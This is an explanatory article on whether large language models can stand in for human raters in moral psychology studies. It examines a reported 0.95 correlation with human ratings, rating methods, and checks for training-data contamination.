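# Language models as simulated participants in moral psychology experiments

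## Moral rating studies and what it means to simulate a participant

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong. Much of its evidence comes from studies in which participants judge scenarios, or vignettes, which are short written descriptions of an act or situation. Participants usually give their judgment by picking a number on a scale. A simulated participant is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that answers the study's questions in place of a person. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between one model's ratings and the average human ratings of 464 moral scenarios. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. The significance of this result depends on how people and the model each produce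 their ratings.

### An ordinary scenario study

Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Impression formation stimuli*, ran a typical moral rating study. To give other researchers a reusable set of described acts, they assembled 160 one-sentence statements about a "Person X", writing 94 themselves and adapting 66 from earlier work. They intended 48 to be morally good and 48 to be morally bad. The other 64 were neutral or concerned competence rather than morals, such as failing a driving test for the fourth time.

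They then recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person read 40 statements, because pre-testing suggested that people tire after that many, and each statement received 100 ratings. The moral question was "How morally bad or good is the behavior described in the statement?", and participants answered on a scale from -4 (very morally bad) through 0 (neutral) to +4 (very morally good).

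In one of the statements, Person X finds a wallet with $50 in it, takes the money and leaves the wallet on the floor. The average of its 100 ratings, the item mean, was -2.35. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating is from that average, was 1.88. Setting fire to the community hall in the middle of the night had an item mean of -3.67 and a standard deviation of 0.68. The raters agreed more about the arson than about the wallet, though part of the difference comes from the scale, because ratings that average close to its end at -4 cannot vary as widely.

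An item's mean rating can hide disagreement among raters. Forgiving a partner who has been cheating for two years had a mean rating of +1.02, or mildly good, with a standard deviation of 1.95. On this scale, a standard deviation that large around that mean is possible only if some raters gave a negative rating.

With 100 raters, chance alone moves the mean rating of the wallet item by about a fifth of a point (the standard deviation, 1.88, divided by the square root of 100). A new sample and a slightly different question can move a mean further. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked a new group of Americans to rate some of the same sentences, again from -4 to +4, but by how ethical each act was. Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor scored -2.36, compared with -2.08 in the earlier study. Campaigning to release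 wrongfully convicted prisoners scored 2.6, compared with 3.27, and its standard deviation roughly doubled, from 1.07 to 2.19. The human rating of a scenario therefore depends on the sample and the question, and a model that misses it by a few tenths of a point may be doing no worse than a second group of people would.

Rating scales differ between studies. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong), so participants could not rate an action as good. Its scenarios came from a standard set, including one in which a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body. The researchers had to adapt a scenario about national loyalty for Polish participants, changing an American ambassador in Great Britain to a Polish one in Germany.

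Researchers can use item means to choose materials. *Did he or didn't he?* studied whether false information about a person continues to affect impressions after it is retracted, and needed one harmless act and one clearly immoral one. Its researchers took both from the collection by Mickelberg and colleagues. The harmless act was, roughly, mispronouncing a restaurant menu (0.06), and the immoral one was an affair with a best friend's wife (-3.40). They also needed statements that nobody had rated, so they wrote 17 and paid for a pilot test with another 100 people.

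### How a language model produces a rating

A language model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Schröder and colleagues compare this to a die with an enormous number of sides, on which more likely tokens occupy more sides. The program rolls the die, adds the resulting token to the text, and rolls again. If a researcher gives it the wallet statement and the rating question, it will probably write a number next. The number may change if the researcher asks again, because the program rolls the die again.

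Letting the model write and then reading off its answer is one of two methods that Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, describe. Their other method fixes the permitted answers beforehand and computes the probability of each, with no rolling at all. For a prompt *s* and a rating *r* on the nine-point scale, this comes to

$$p(r) = \frac{P(r \mid s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{r=-4}^{4} P(r \mid s)$$

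Here *Z* is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted answers rather than on other text, such as a refusal. Before running the experiment, Aher and colleagues adjust the wording of a prompt until *Z* is close to 1, so that they don't choose the wording based on the results. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the products gives the average that the ratings would approach if the question were repeated indefinitely.

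The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples (mostly internet text, for a language model) and adjust it until it picks up the patterns. Post-training then refines the model, in part through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Many recent systems also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the rating depends on the reasoning they happened to write.

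None of these training stages aims to reproduce the average answer of 100 Americans on Prolific. Pre-training might get a model close to it anyway, since people's writing contains a great deal of moral opinion. Post-training can move the model away from it. Aher and colleagues had models simulate ordinary people guessing obscure quantities. With recent models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave the exact melting point of aluminum, 660 degrees centigrade. Earlier models did not do this, and Aher and colleagues suspect that training models to be more truthful caused the change. Such accuracy is useful in an assistant, but it makes a model worse at simulating the public.

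Prompts vary a lot. In the general recipe that Schröder and colleagues give, the prompt describes the person to simulate (American women over 40, for instance), then presents the scenario and the questionnaire. A prompt with such a description is called a persona prompt. Aher and colleagues describe the person only by a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson", and change the name to simulate many participants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, report richer descriptions that include age, education, personality and values, and give the usual term for the resulting groups of simulated participants, "silicon samples".

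Yet a prompt for moral ratings need not describe anyone. In their own experiment, Schröder and colleagues gave the models the instructions that the human participants had read, some example scenarios with their ratings (making this a few-shot prompt), and then the new scenarios. The model is presumably simulating the average rater behind the examples, but the prompt does not specify this.

The same output can be used to study the model itself or to estimate how people would respond. Li, Chen and colleagues separate these two uses and argue that they need different standards. If a model rates the wallet thief -4, that rating suggests only that the model is strict, but as an estimate of what Americans said, it is wrong by 1.65 points.

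### Item means, spread and effects

Even when its purpose is settled, a simulation may have to reproduce three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The least demanding is the item mean. For the wallet, the model has to land near -2.35, and for the arson near -3.67.

Reproducing the spread means producing something like the 100 separate answers, with a standard deviation near 1.88. A model that answers -2 a hundred times is close to the item mean, but its answers show no disagreement. Dillion and colleagues write that any given model "can act as only a single participant", since it tends to reduce the opinions of the many people it learned from to the most common one.

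Most experiments are meant to measure the effect of an experimental change. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, a brain-stimulation experiment, has the usual design. Each scenario has a sentence of context, a sentence on what the protagonist believed and did, and a sentence on what happened. The researchers varied whether the protagonist meant harm and whether harm occurred, which makes four combinations. They kept much else fixed, so that the harm, for example, was always a physical injury and always came from an action rather than an omission. Researchers running such a study want to know how much worse the judgement gets when the harm is intended, and don't care much whether a given version scores -2 or -2.5.

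The difference between two ratings is easier to get wrong than the ratings themselves. In a hypothetical example, people rate an intended harm -3 and an accident -1, while a model rates them -2.5 and -1.5. Each of the model's ratings is off by half a point, which looks small in a collection whose item means run from -3.78 to 3.63. But people's ratings differ by two points and the model's by only one, so the model has missed half of the effect.

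Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared how accurately models predict participants' answers with how accurately they estimate the effects of interventions. They had three small models answer as each of the 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment, which tested 11 ways of changing people's beliefs and behavior across 62 countries. The models' average error in predicting answers was 1.07 times that of simple regression formulas, but their error in estimating effects was 2.10 times as large as the formulas' error. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched the untreated group's answers, the error in estimating effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

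The result may not carry over from climate to morality, and larger models might narrow the gap. Much of the error came from a behavioral outcome, which rating studies do not include, but the gap also appeared for beliefs and policy support. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat accurate ratings as proof that simulated effects are accurate.

### Why researchers want simulated raters

The study by Mickelberg and colleagues cost £600 in payments (400 people at £1.50) and took about 100 hours of participants' time. That is affordable, but the expense grows with the number of versions of a scenario being tested. A scenario with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 versions. Collecting 100 ratings of each would take 2,560 people if every person rated 40 versions. A language model can rate all the versions without fatigue.

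*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two different ways to use simulated participants. One is to try many designs on a model first, spot confusing questions, and then test the most promising version on people. Dillion and colleagues similarly suggest running "dozens of half-baked ideas" past a model, or piloting new questions on it. The pilot test of 17 unrated statements would suit this approach. A bad simulation does limited damage here because people still supply the final data, though it could steer researchers away from an idea that would have worked.

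The other way, which Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate, is to check the model against people on some cases and then use it alone on others. The large savings come from this approach, but it could also let errors into the findings unnoticed.

Li, Chen and colleagues point out that simulations can also cover sensitive situations that researchers could not ethically put real participants through. Moral psychologists have long faced that limit, and have usually worked around it by describing the situation instead of creating it.

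The best-known example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Participants can read this in ten seconds and say whether pulling the lever is acceptable. Few researchers could stage it, because a faithful version would put six lives at risk and a convincing fake would have to make participants believe they were about to kill someone. Researchers have staged milder choices, such as the one with mice and electric shocks in the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*. Written scenarios are also easier to vary, since an experimenter can swap the lever for a push, or one victim for another, by editing a few words.

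Moral rating studies give up some realism. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, worry that trolley problems and similar cases may be too far from ordinary moral life, and from the state of mind of a person in a real emergency, to teach much about either. McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018), in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, criticize the whole field for relying "nearly exclusively on text stimuli" and offer 69 video clips of immoral acts as a remedy.

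Moral rating studies rely on text, which makes their participants easier to simulate, because the person and the model receive the same sentence and return the same kind of number. Dillion and colleagues expect models to be ill-suited to studies that observe behaviour, such as whether people drop litter, so a rating study is about as favourable a test as a model could get. It tests how well a model predicts what people say about a described act. Neither the model's ratings nor the human ratings establish what people would do if they faced the choice themselves.

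### From rated cases to unrated ones

A researcher who already has human ratings of a scenario has little need for a model's, so the model is useful mainly for scenarios that nobody has rated. But those scenarios have no human ratings to check the model's answers against. Schröder and colleagues relay an argument from earlier critics that if every new use requires fresh human data to confirm that the simulation works, researchers could simply use the human data.

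Dillion and colleagues offer the beginnings of a good reason to expect agreement to carry over to new scenarios. They suggest that moral judgements depend largely on a few structural features of a scenario: an agent who acts on purpose, damage that the agent causes, and a vulnerable victim. A model that picks up those features in familiar cases should also pick them up in new ones. Schröder and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that a model's success extends to text that resembles its training text, and that a new scenario can have almost the same wording as an old one but a different meaning. Both accounts predict high agreement on published scenarios, but they differ on whether a model that matches people's judgements on those scenarios will also do so on scenarios people have not rated.

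## The 2023 report of a 0.95 correlation

The correlation of 0.95 comes from one box in a four-page article that Danica Dillion and three colleagues published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in July 2023. Dillion and Kurt Gray were psychologists at the University of North Carolina. Niket Tandon and Yuling Gu worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers had helped build Delphi, an earlier system for predicting moral judgements. The four write that they initially doubted a language model could capture human judgements at all.

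### How the comparison worked

The scenarios came from five published papers that included human ratings. One, by Mickelberg and colleagues, has a statement about saving someone from being hit by a car. Another, by Clifford and colleagues (2015), has a standard set of scenarios based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as harm, fairness and loyalty. In one of these scenarios, a man lashes his pony with a whip for breaking loose from its pen.

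The other three papers were narrower. Cook and Kuhn (2021) studied how people judge misbehaviour outside working hours, such as yelling at a server. Effron (2022) tested whether bad deeds, such as stealing a parking space, seem less unethical when people come across them repeatedly. Grizzard and colleagues (2021) examined how audiences judge characters, using acts that included cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him.

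Dillion and colleagues set aside 16 of the Mickelberg statements as examples and tested the model on the remaining 464 scenarios. The Mickelberg collection has only 160 statements, so at most 144 of the 464 came from it. At least 320 came from papers that contributed no examples to the prompt, so the model was not just continuing a list from one source.

The online essay *How are those AI participants doing anyway* describes the prompt, which contained an instruction, four examples drawn at random from the sixteen, and the new scenario, in that order. The examples showed the model what form the answer should take and roughly how bad an act has to be to be rated -3, without retraining it.

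The model was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Dillion and colleagues computed the correlation between its ratings and the mean human ratings across all 464 scenarios. They also checked whether the model had simply memorized the scenarios.

Axios wrote in its news report on the study, *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. A model could reach a correlation of 0.95 without matching a single item mean exactly, but the phrase is easy to misread as meaning that 95% of the answers were right.

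Reports also differ on which model Dillion and colleagues used. Axios calls it the "ChatGPT API", and Schröder and colleagues name GPT-3.5-Turbo. When Schröder and colleagues repeated the comparison on 30 of the scenarios, they were testing a model related to the original. They still found a very high correlation for GPT-3.5-Turbo and for three other models, so the result does not seem to depend on one version. An exact repetition may be impossible because companies change and withdraw their models. But Dillion and colleagues posted the scenarios and the model's outputs online, so anyone can recompute the correlation.

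A further analysis divided the people who had rated the Mickelberg statements by gender and by age, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 in every group. This is weak evidence that the model can stand in for men and women, or for younger and older people, separately, because the groups appear to largely agree with each other about these acts. If the same model ratings correlate above 0.93 with both men's and women's averages, those two averages must correlate with each other at more than about 0.73, and probably much higher. A model could therefore produce these results without capturing any difference between men and women.

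### Earlier attempts to predict moral judgements

Two earlier projects had tried to get moral judgements from language models. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, used BERT, an older model trained on books and the English Wikipedia. BERT can convert a sentence into a list of hundreds of numbers, which give the sentence's position in a space with as many dimensions. The researchers looked for a direction in that space that runs from bad acts to good ones, rather than asking BERT for ratings.

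To find it, they took 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" to "smile", and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?". They then computed the direction along which the positions of these questions varied most. Bad acts lay toward one end of it and good acts toward the other. The moral score of any new phrase is its position along that direction:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{m}$$

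Here **u** is the list of numbers for the phrase, and **m** is a vector of length 1 that points in the moral direction. Schramowski and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most extreme, scored -1.

For comparison, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries answered 117 moral questions with yes or no. The human score was the share of yes answers, rescaled to run from -1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes). BERT's scores correlated 0.78 with the students' and 0.79 with the online workers'. Some of the individual scores were far apart:

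| Act | BERT | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Stealing money | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.6 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT's score for "killing time" shows that the method's scores depended on more than the verb. But the researchers had picked most of their starting verbs from acts that earlier work had identified as positive or negative. When they used randomly chosen verbs instead, the correlation with human scores was moderate at best.

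Dillion and colleagues cite the earlier result of 0.79 and object that it concerns binary judgements, immoral or not, which put murder and lying in the same class. The objection is only partly fair, since averaging many yes-or-no answers gives a graded score. But that score measures how many people object to an act, not how strongly. The students scored killing people and stealing money identically, at -1.0, because they were unanimous about both. A nine-point scale lets people rate killing as worse. The two studies also used different items, so the rise from 0.79 to 0.95 doesn't measure how much the models improved.

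In a smaller trial, Schramowski and colleagues used a method similar to the later one. They gave GPT-3 two questions with their answers ("Should I kill?" and "Should I love?") and then asked it the remaining questions. It matched the majority human answer 86% of the time, compared with 54% for random guessing.

Delphi's developers taught a model moral knowledge directly instead of looking for what it had picked up by accident. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the system and its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that crowdworkers had supplied for several earlier datasets. Delphi replies with a short verdict. For example, it classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

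The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), came out more than three years later. It reported that Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training, compared with 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Dillion and colleagues, however, had reported that GPT-3.5 outperformed Delphi.

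Both results can be true, because each test favored the system that did better on it. Jiang and colleagues took their test items from the same sources as Delphi's training data, and they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no examples in the prompt. Such examples can help a great deal, and they raised GPT-3's accuracy from 60.2% to 82.8%. Dillion and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples and scored it on a graded scale, but Delphi's developers had trained Delphi to give verdicts like "it's rude" and to sort acts into good, bad and neutral.

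Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act, as in the bear example. In every case, the added context moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's. When they also required the size of the change to match, agreement fell to 74.5%. Some of Delphi's mistakes were ones that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries that Delphi handles badly.

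Critics questioned whether Delphi had learned morality specifically. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points to its verdict that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection of judgments by arguing that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral and merely conventional rules. That may justify including etiquette, but it does little to justify including medical advice. The Mickelberg study avoids the problem because its raters were explicitly asked how morally good or bad each act was.

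Dillion and colleagues' result was new mainly because it took so little preparation. They used a general-purpose model and sixteen examples, without specially training the model on moral judgements or searching through its internal numbers.

### What Dillion and colleagues concluded

The researchers who reported the 0.95 correlation call it "just one anecdote" and make no strong claims about how closely language models' judgments match people's, on moral questions or any others. They expect that models will probably never fully replace human participants. They suggest trying out ideas and questions on a model before a study, and using one afterwards as an extra check on the results from people.

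They also recommend a "broadly Bayesian perspective", in which researchers adjust their confidence in a hypothesis as evidence arrives. Answers from a model should change that confidence only slightly. Someone who is 60% confident might go to 65% after a simulation that supports the hypothesis, but not to 95%.

The sample is one reason to treat the correlation with caution. Dillion and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about Western English speakers, who wrote most of the training text, and say that models cannot represent peoples who are missing from it, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. They also hold that any one model counts as a single participant. If so, the 464 ratings all come from one participant whose opinions are unusually close to average, and asking the same model again does not add another participant.

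Gray went a little further in his interview with Axios, asking whether anyone needs to question people if GPT gives the same answers. But he also stressed that GPT is an AI system, not the human beings psychologists want to understand, and that distortion can arise at any stage between people's responses and the model's.

The article has a diagram of those stages. Human minds produce human expression, which includes speech, writing and answers to surveys. Training turns a vast amount of that expression into a language model, which then produces its own expression. Psychologists normally study minds by giving people scenarios or by collecting what they write unprompted, such as social media posts. In the diagram, researchers can study a model in the same two ways, by prompting it with scenarios, as Dillion and colleagues did, or by collecting large amounts of the text it generates.

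The correlation of 0.95 is between people's answers and the model's answers to the same scenarios. It doesn't measure how either produced those answers. A person might rate an act -3 after imagining how the victim felt, while the model might give the same rating because its training text describes similar acts harshly. Matching answers are enough for a researcher who only wants to predict ratings, but they are weaker evidence of how people arrive at them.

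### Why moral judgements might be easy to predict

Dillion and colleagues suggest that morality may be an especially easy subject for a language model because the features they think drive moral judgements (an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim) may be easy to detect in text. For example, a short description of someone yelling at a server includes all three.

They extend the idea to other subjects where something explicit in the text drives people's answers. When people judge how much of a mind something has, it matters whether the text describes a human or a kind of animal. In an economic game, the explicit feature may be a clear table of payoffs. If this is right, a high correlation for moral scenarios gives little reason to expect one in studies where the deciding factor is less explicit in the text.

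Dillion and colleagues expect models to do worse where intuitions compete, and they give two examples from their own data. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. They suggest that the model may have missed the conflict between team loyalty and good sportsmanship. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, perhaps because it gave too little weight to protecting comrades and country.

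Both errors fit the explanation from detectable features quite well. The disloyal coach injures nobody, so a judge who looked only for damage and a victim would find little to condemn. Killing an enemy soldier involves an intentional agent, damage and a victim, so the same judge would condemn it harshly. But Dillion and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and two examples out of 464 scenarios could fit many explanations.

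Later ratings suggest a simpler account of the war example. Schröder and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model, to rate the execution of a squad of surrendering enemy troops. People rated it -2.49 on average, with a large standard deviation of 2.37, and the model rated it -4. The model's rating was also about a point and a half below people's for copying a classmate's answers on an exam (-3.8 versus -2.24), which involves no comrades to protect. At least in this newer model, the low rating for killing in war may be part of a general tendency to rate bad acts near the bottom of the scale.

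Vocabulary could explain the main result just as well as detectable features could. Words such as "whip", "steal" and "shame" appear mostly in descriptions of bad behaviour, so a model could rate many of the scenarios correctly from their wording, without working out who did what to whom. In published scenarios, the wording and the moral features usually suggest the same rating. Dillion and colleagues did not vary the two separately, for instance by keeping the whip and the pony but changing whether the man meant to strike the pony.

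## Checking whether the model has already seen the scenarios

The moral-features and vocabulary explanations both assume that the model derived its ratings from the scenario in the prompt, but it could have copied them from its training text. The five source papers appeared between 2015 and 2022, and OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, so at least some of the scenarios were probably online while the company was collecting training text.

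Researchers call a model contaminated when its training text included the material used to test it. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, an essay from the Basque language technology centre HiTZ, distinguishes contamination from memorization, in which the model can write out large parts of that material. A model can be trained on a scenario without being able to reproduce it.

### What could have been in the training text

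If the training text contained only the wording of a scenario, such as the one about a man whipping his pony for breaking loose, the model would have no rating to copy.

Published ratings are a more serious problem because a model could have memorized them. Mickelberg and colleagues released the mean rating for each item so that other researchers could look it up. A model that had memorized the table could answer -2.35 for the stolen wallet money without being able to judge theft, but it would have no memorized answer for a scenario that nobody had rated. Memorization could explain the entire 0.95 correlation, in which case the correlation would not be evidence of how well the model predicts ratings of new scenarios.

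The training text may also have included discussion of a study's finding. The title of Effron's paper, for example, states its result about repeated bad deeds. A model trained on that title could lower its simulated condemnation of a repeated deed because it has seen the result, even if nothing else in its training would produce the effect. This matters a lot for anyone simulating an experiment, though little for the item means of 464 scenarios.

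Hiding a known experiment from a model is difficult. Ashery and colleagues had language models play a "naming game", in which paired players try to choose the same name, and reported that the models spontaneously developed conventions resembling human social norms. *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (Barrie and Tornberg, 2025) argues that the models recognized the structure of the game, despite precautions to prevent this, and reproduced conventions from their training text. By the same reasoning, replacing the trolley with a runaway mine cart may not disguise the trolley problem.

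### Asking the model to recite

A tester can check for memorized text by giving the model the opening of a scenario, having it write the rest and comparing the result with the published wording. Many endings are easy to guess, so the tester should do the same with newly written scenarios to see how often the model guesses correctly. The tester can also remove a word that few people would guess and ask the model to fill it in. Filling in "beard" in the scenario about shaming a local elder is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the sentence than filling in "money" after "steal".

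To check ratings, the tester asks the model for an item's published mean to two decimal places. Someone whose guesses were spread evenly within half a point of the true mean would hit the exact figure about once in 100 tries. Five exact answers out of ten would therefore be close to proof of memorization.

Failure to recite the scenarios proves much less than success would, because the model may need a different prompt, or its post-training may discourage it from reproducing documents. Training on a table of ratings could also have shifted the model's answers toward the published values without enabling it to repeat any of them exactly.

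Dillion and colleagues checked for contamination, but their article describes the checks in only one sentence and gives no figures. They write that the checks were meant to ensure that GPT had not merely "memorized" the scenarios, and they refer readers to a project website for the details. Because the sentence mentions scenarios but not ratings, a reader of the article cannot tell whether the checks covered the more serious possibility that GPT had memorized the ratings.

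Later researchers may be unable to fill such a gap once a company withdraws the model. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action across 125 countries?* included three extra checks for memorization, but one follow-up test of its predictions had to use Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the main study had used.

### Comparing material from before and after the cutoff

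A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer added no more text. If the model does well on material from before that date and badly on similar material from after it, contamination is the likely explanation. HiTZ describes a case from March 2023 in which the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

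The same comparison is partly possible for the 464 moral scenarios. Two of the five source papers, by Effron and by Mickelberg and colleagues, date from 2022. Developers usually stop collecting text before releasing a model, so both papers may have appeared too late to be in text-davinci-003's training data. The model's ratings still correlated above 0.93 with the Mickelberg ratings in every gender and age group. If its training data was collected before those ratings were public, the model cannot have copied them.

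That is better evidence against memorized ratings than the article's sentence about leakage checks. But some of the Mickelberg statements came from earlier work, which may have included ratings, and researchers sometimes post data well before a paper comes out. The statements written specially for the collection would be a better test.

A rough calculation shows how much memorization it would take to produce the overall result. Suppose the model has memorized the exact item means of a fraction *f* of the scenarios, and its ratings of the rest correlate with people's at *r*₀. If both groups of scenarios have the same average and spread, in the human ratings and in the model's, the overall correlation is

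$$r = f + (1 - f)\,r_0$$

If the model's correlation with human ratings is only 0.5 on unfamiliar scenarios, the memorized fraction *f* must be 0.9, or about 418 of the 464 scenarios, for the overall correlation *r* to reach 0.95. If the correlation on unfamiliar scenarios is 0.8, *f* must still be 0.75. A few dozen memorized ratings would barely change *r*, so contamination is a good explanation only if it was very extensive.

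Newer models are harder to check. Hewitt, one of the researchers who tested GPT-4 on unpublished experiments, told Stanford University (2025) that newer models' training data includes more recent studies and that some models search the web while answering. If a model can search the web, using studies published after its training cutoff doesn't ensure that it hasn't seen them. He suggested that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been on the internet.

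Testing can itself cause contamination, because companies may train on what users type. Balloccu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed OpenAI's models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in the first year after release. The 464 scenarios are also online, along with GPT-3.5's ratings of them. High agreement on those scenarios is therefore weaker evidence from a 2026 model than it was from a 2023 model.

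### Predicting experiments before their publication

The largest test on unseen material concerns experimental effects. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before collecting data.

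For each experiment, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials, the answer scale and the profile of an invented participant, including age, education and party. They repeated this for many profiles and averaged the answers in each condition. The simulated effect was the difference between two of these averages:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

They then correlated the simulated effects with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that preceded the article, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, a slightly different count from the article's. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The journal article also reports high correlations for studies that nobody had published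 or posted by the cutoff, and overall accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

The unpublished studies differed from the published ones and may have been easier to predict, so their higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 did better because it had not seen them. The important result is that performance did not collapse as it did on Codeforces.

GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper *taz*, puts the overestimate at about a factor of two and says that human forecasters show the same pattern. A researcher who based a sample size on a simulated effect would recruit far too few participants, since detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. But the overestimate is also mild evidence against memorization, because a model repeating published effects should get their size right as well as their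 direction.

A model is less likely to have seen an unpublished study's results than its ideas. The hypothesis may have been public in the preregistration, and dozens of earlier papers may have tested something similar. GPT-4 also did less well on a second collection of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that each compare many interventions), although its correlations there were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

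The evidence from unpublished experiments is also limited to GPT-4, so it doesn't show that GPT-3.5, the older model that produced the 0.95 correlation, would do well on scenarios it hadn't seen. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked both models to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, about the same as those of 119 human experts (0.87), while GPT-3.5's correlated only 0.07. Rating a described act is easier than forecasting an effect, so GPT-3.5 may have been good at rating acts even though it was very poor at forecasting.

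### Writing new questions

Researchers can be surest that a model hasn't seen the ratings when they create new items and record the model's predictions before asking people. Rotem Monsa and two colleagues did this with personality questions, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*. They had GPT-4 write one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual, and another from an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then predicted the average answer to each question on a five-point scale. When 600 people later answered the questions, the predictions correlated with their average answers at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones.

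No ratings existed for GPT-4 to memorize. It had written the questions itself, however, and might do worse with questions from someone else.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reworded 72 of the original scenarios, partly to get cases that models were unlikely to have seen. Across four models, correlations were 0.89 to 0.95 for the new versions and 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals. Some of that drop could come from losing the benefit of contamination, and some could come from the new versions being harder to judge.

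New answers to familiar questions make a weaker test, because a model may be able to draw on earlier answers. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in January 2026, then simulated the same respondents with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April. According to its *Appendix B* (2026), at least one of the models came within an average of five percentage points of the real answers on 23 questions. One asked whether 2026 would be better or worse than 2025, which people could hardly have answered years earlier. Another asked about approval of President Trump, which years of earlier polls had already covered. Pew titled its report "Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really" because it did not consider success on some new questions enough to show that models can replace respondents.

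### A new survey with old rounds

A model may have seen some of a test's material but not all of it. Dillion, Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 38 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which gives the same questionnaire to national samples. The final file for the 2022 round, covering 32 countries, came out on August 22, 2025, after both models' training cutoffs.

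The date does not rule out that the model had already seen relevant results. This was the fifth round on the subject, so results from earlier rounds were already public. Because opinions on family life can change slowly, a model that had memorized a country's previous average might get close to the new one just by repeating it. The file that Dillion, Liu and colleagues cite is also version 2.0.0, which suggests that an earlier version existed. National teams may also have published their own figures before the combined file was ready.

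On the 36 questions with fixed answer options, GPT-4.1's predicted averages for individual countries correlated 0.60 with the real ones, and Llama's correlated 0.50. With all countries pooled, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.52. Any leak from earlier rounds should have raised these correlations, so they may overstate the models' predictive ability.

The drop from 0.95 to 0.60 can't be read as the share of the moral result that came from memorization, because the survey asks about contested values in 32 countries, while most of the 464 scenarios describe acts that Americans broadly agree about. It would be more informative to compare the models with a rule that copies each country's average from the previous round. If the rule did as well as GPT-4.1, the survey would provide no evidence that the model could predict opinions beyond those already published.

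### Whether familiar text is enough

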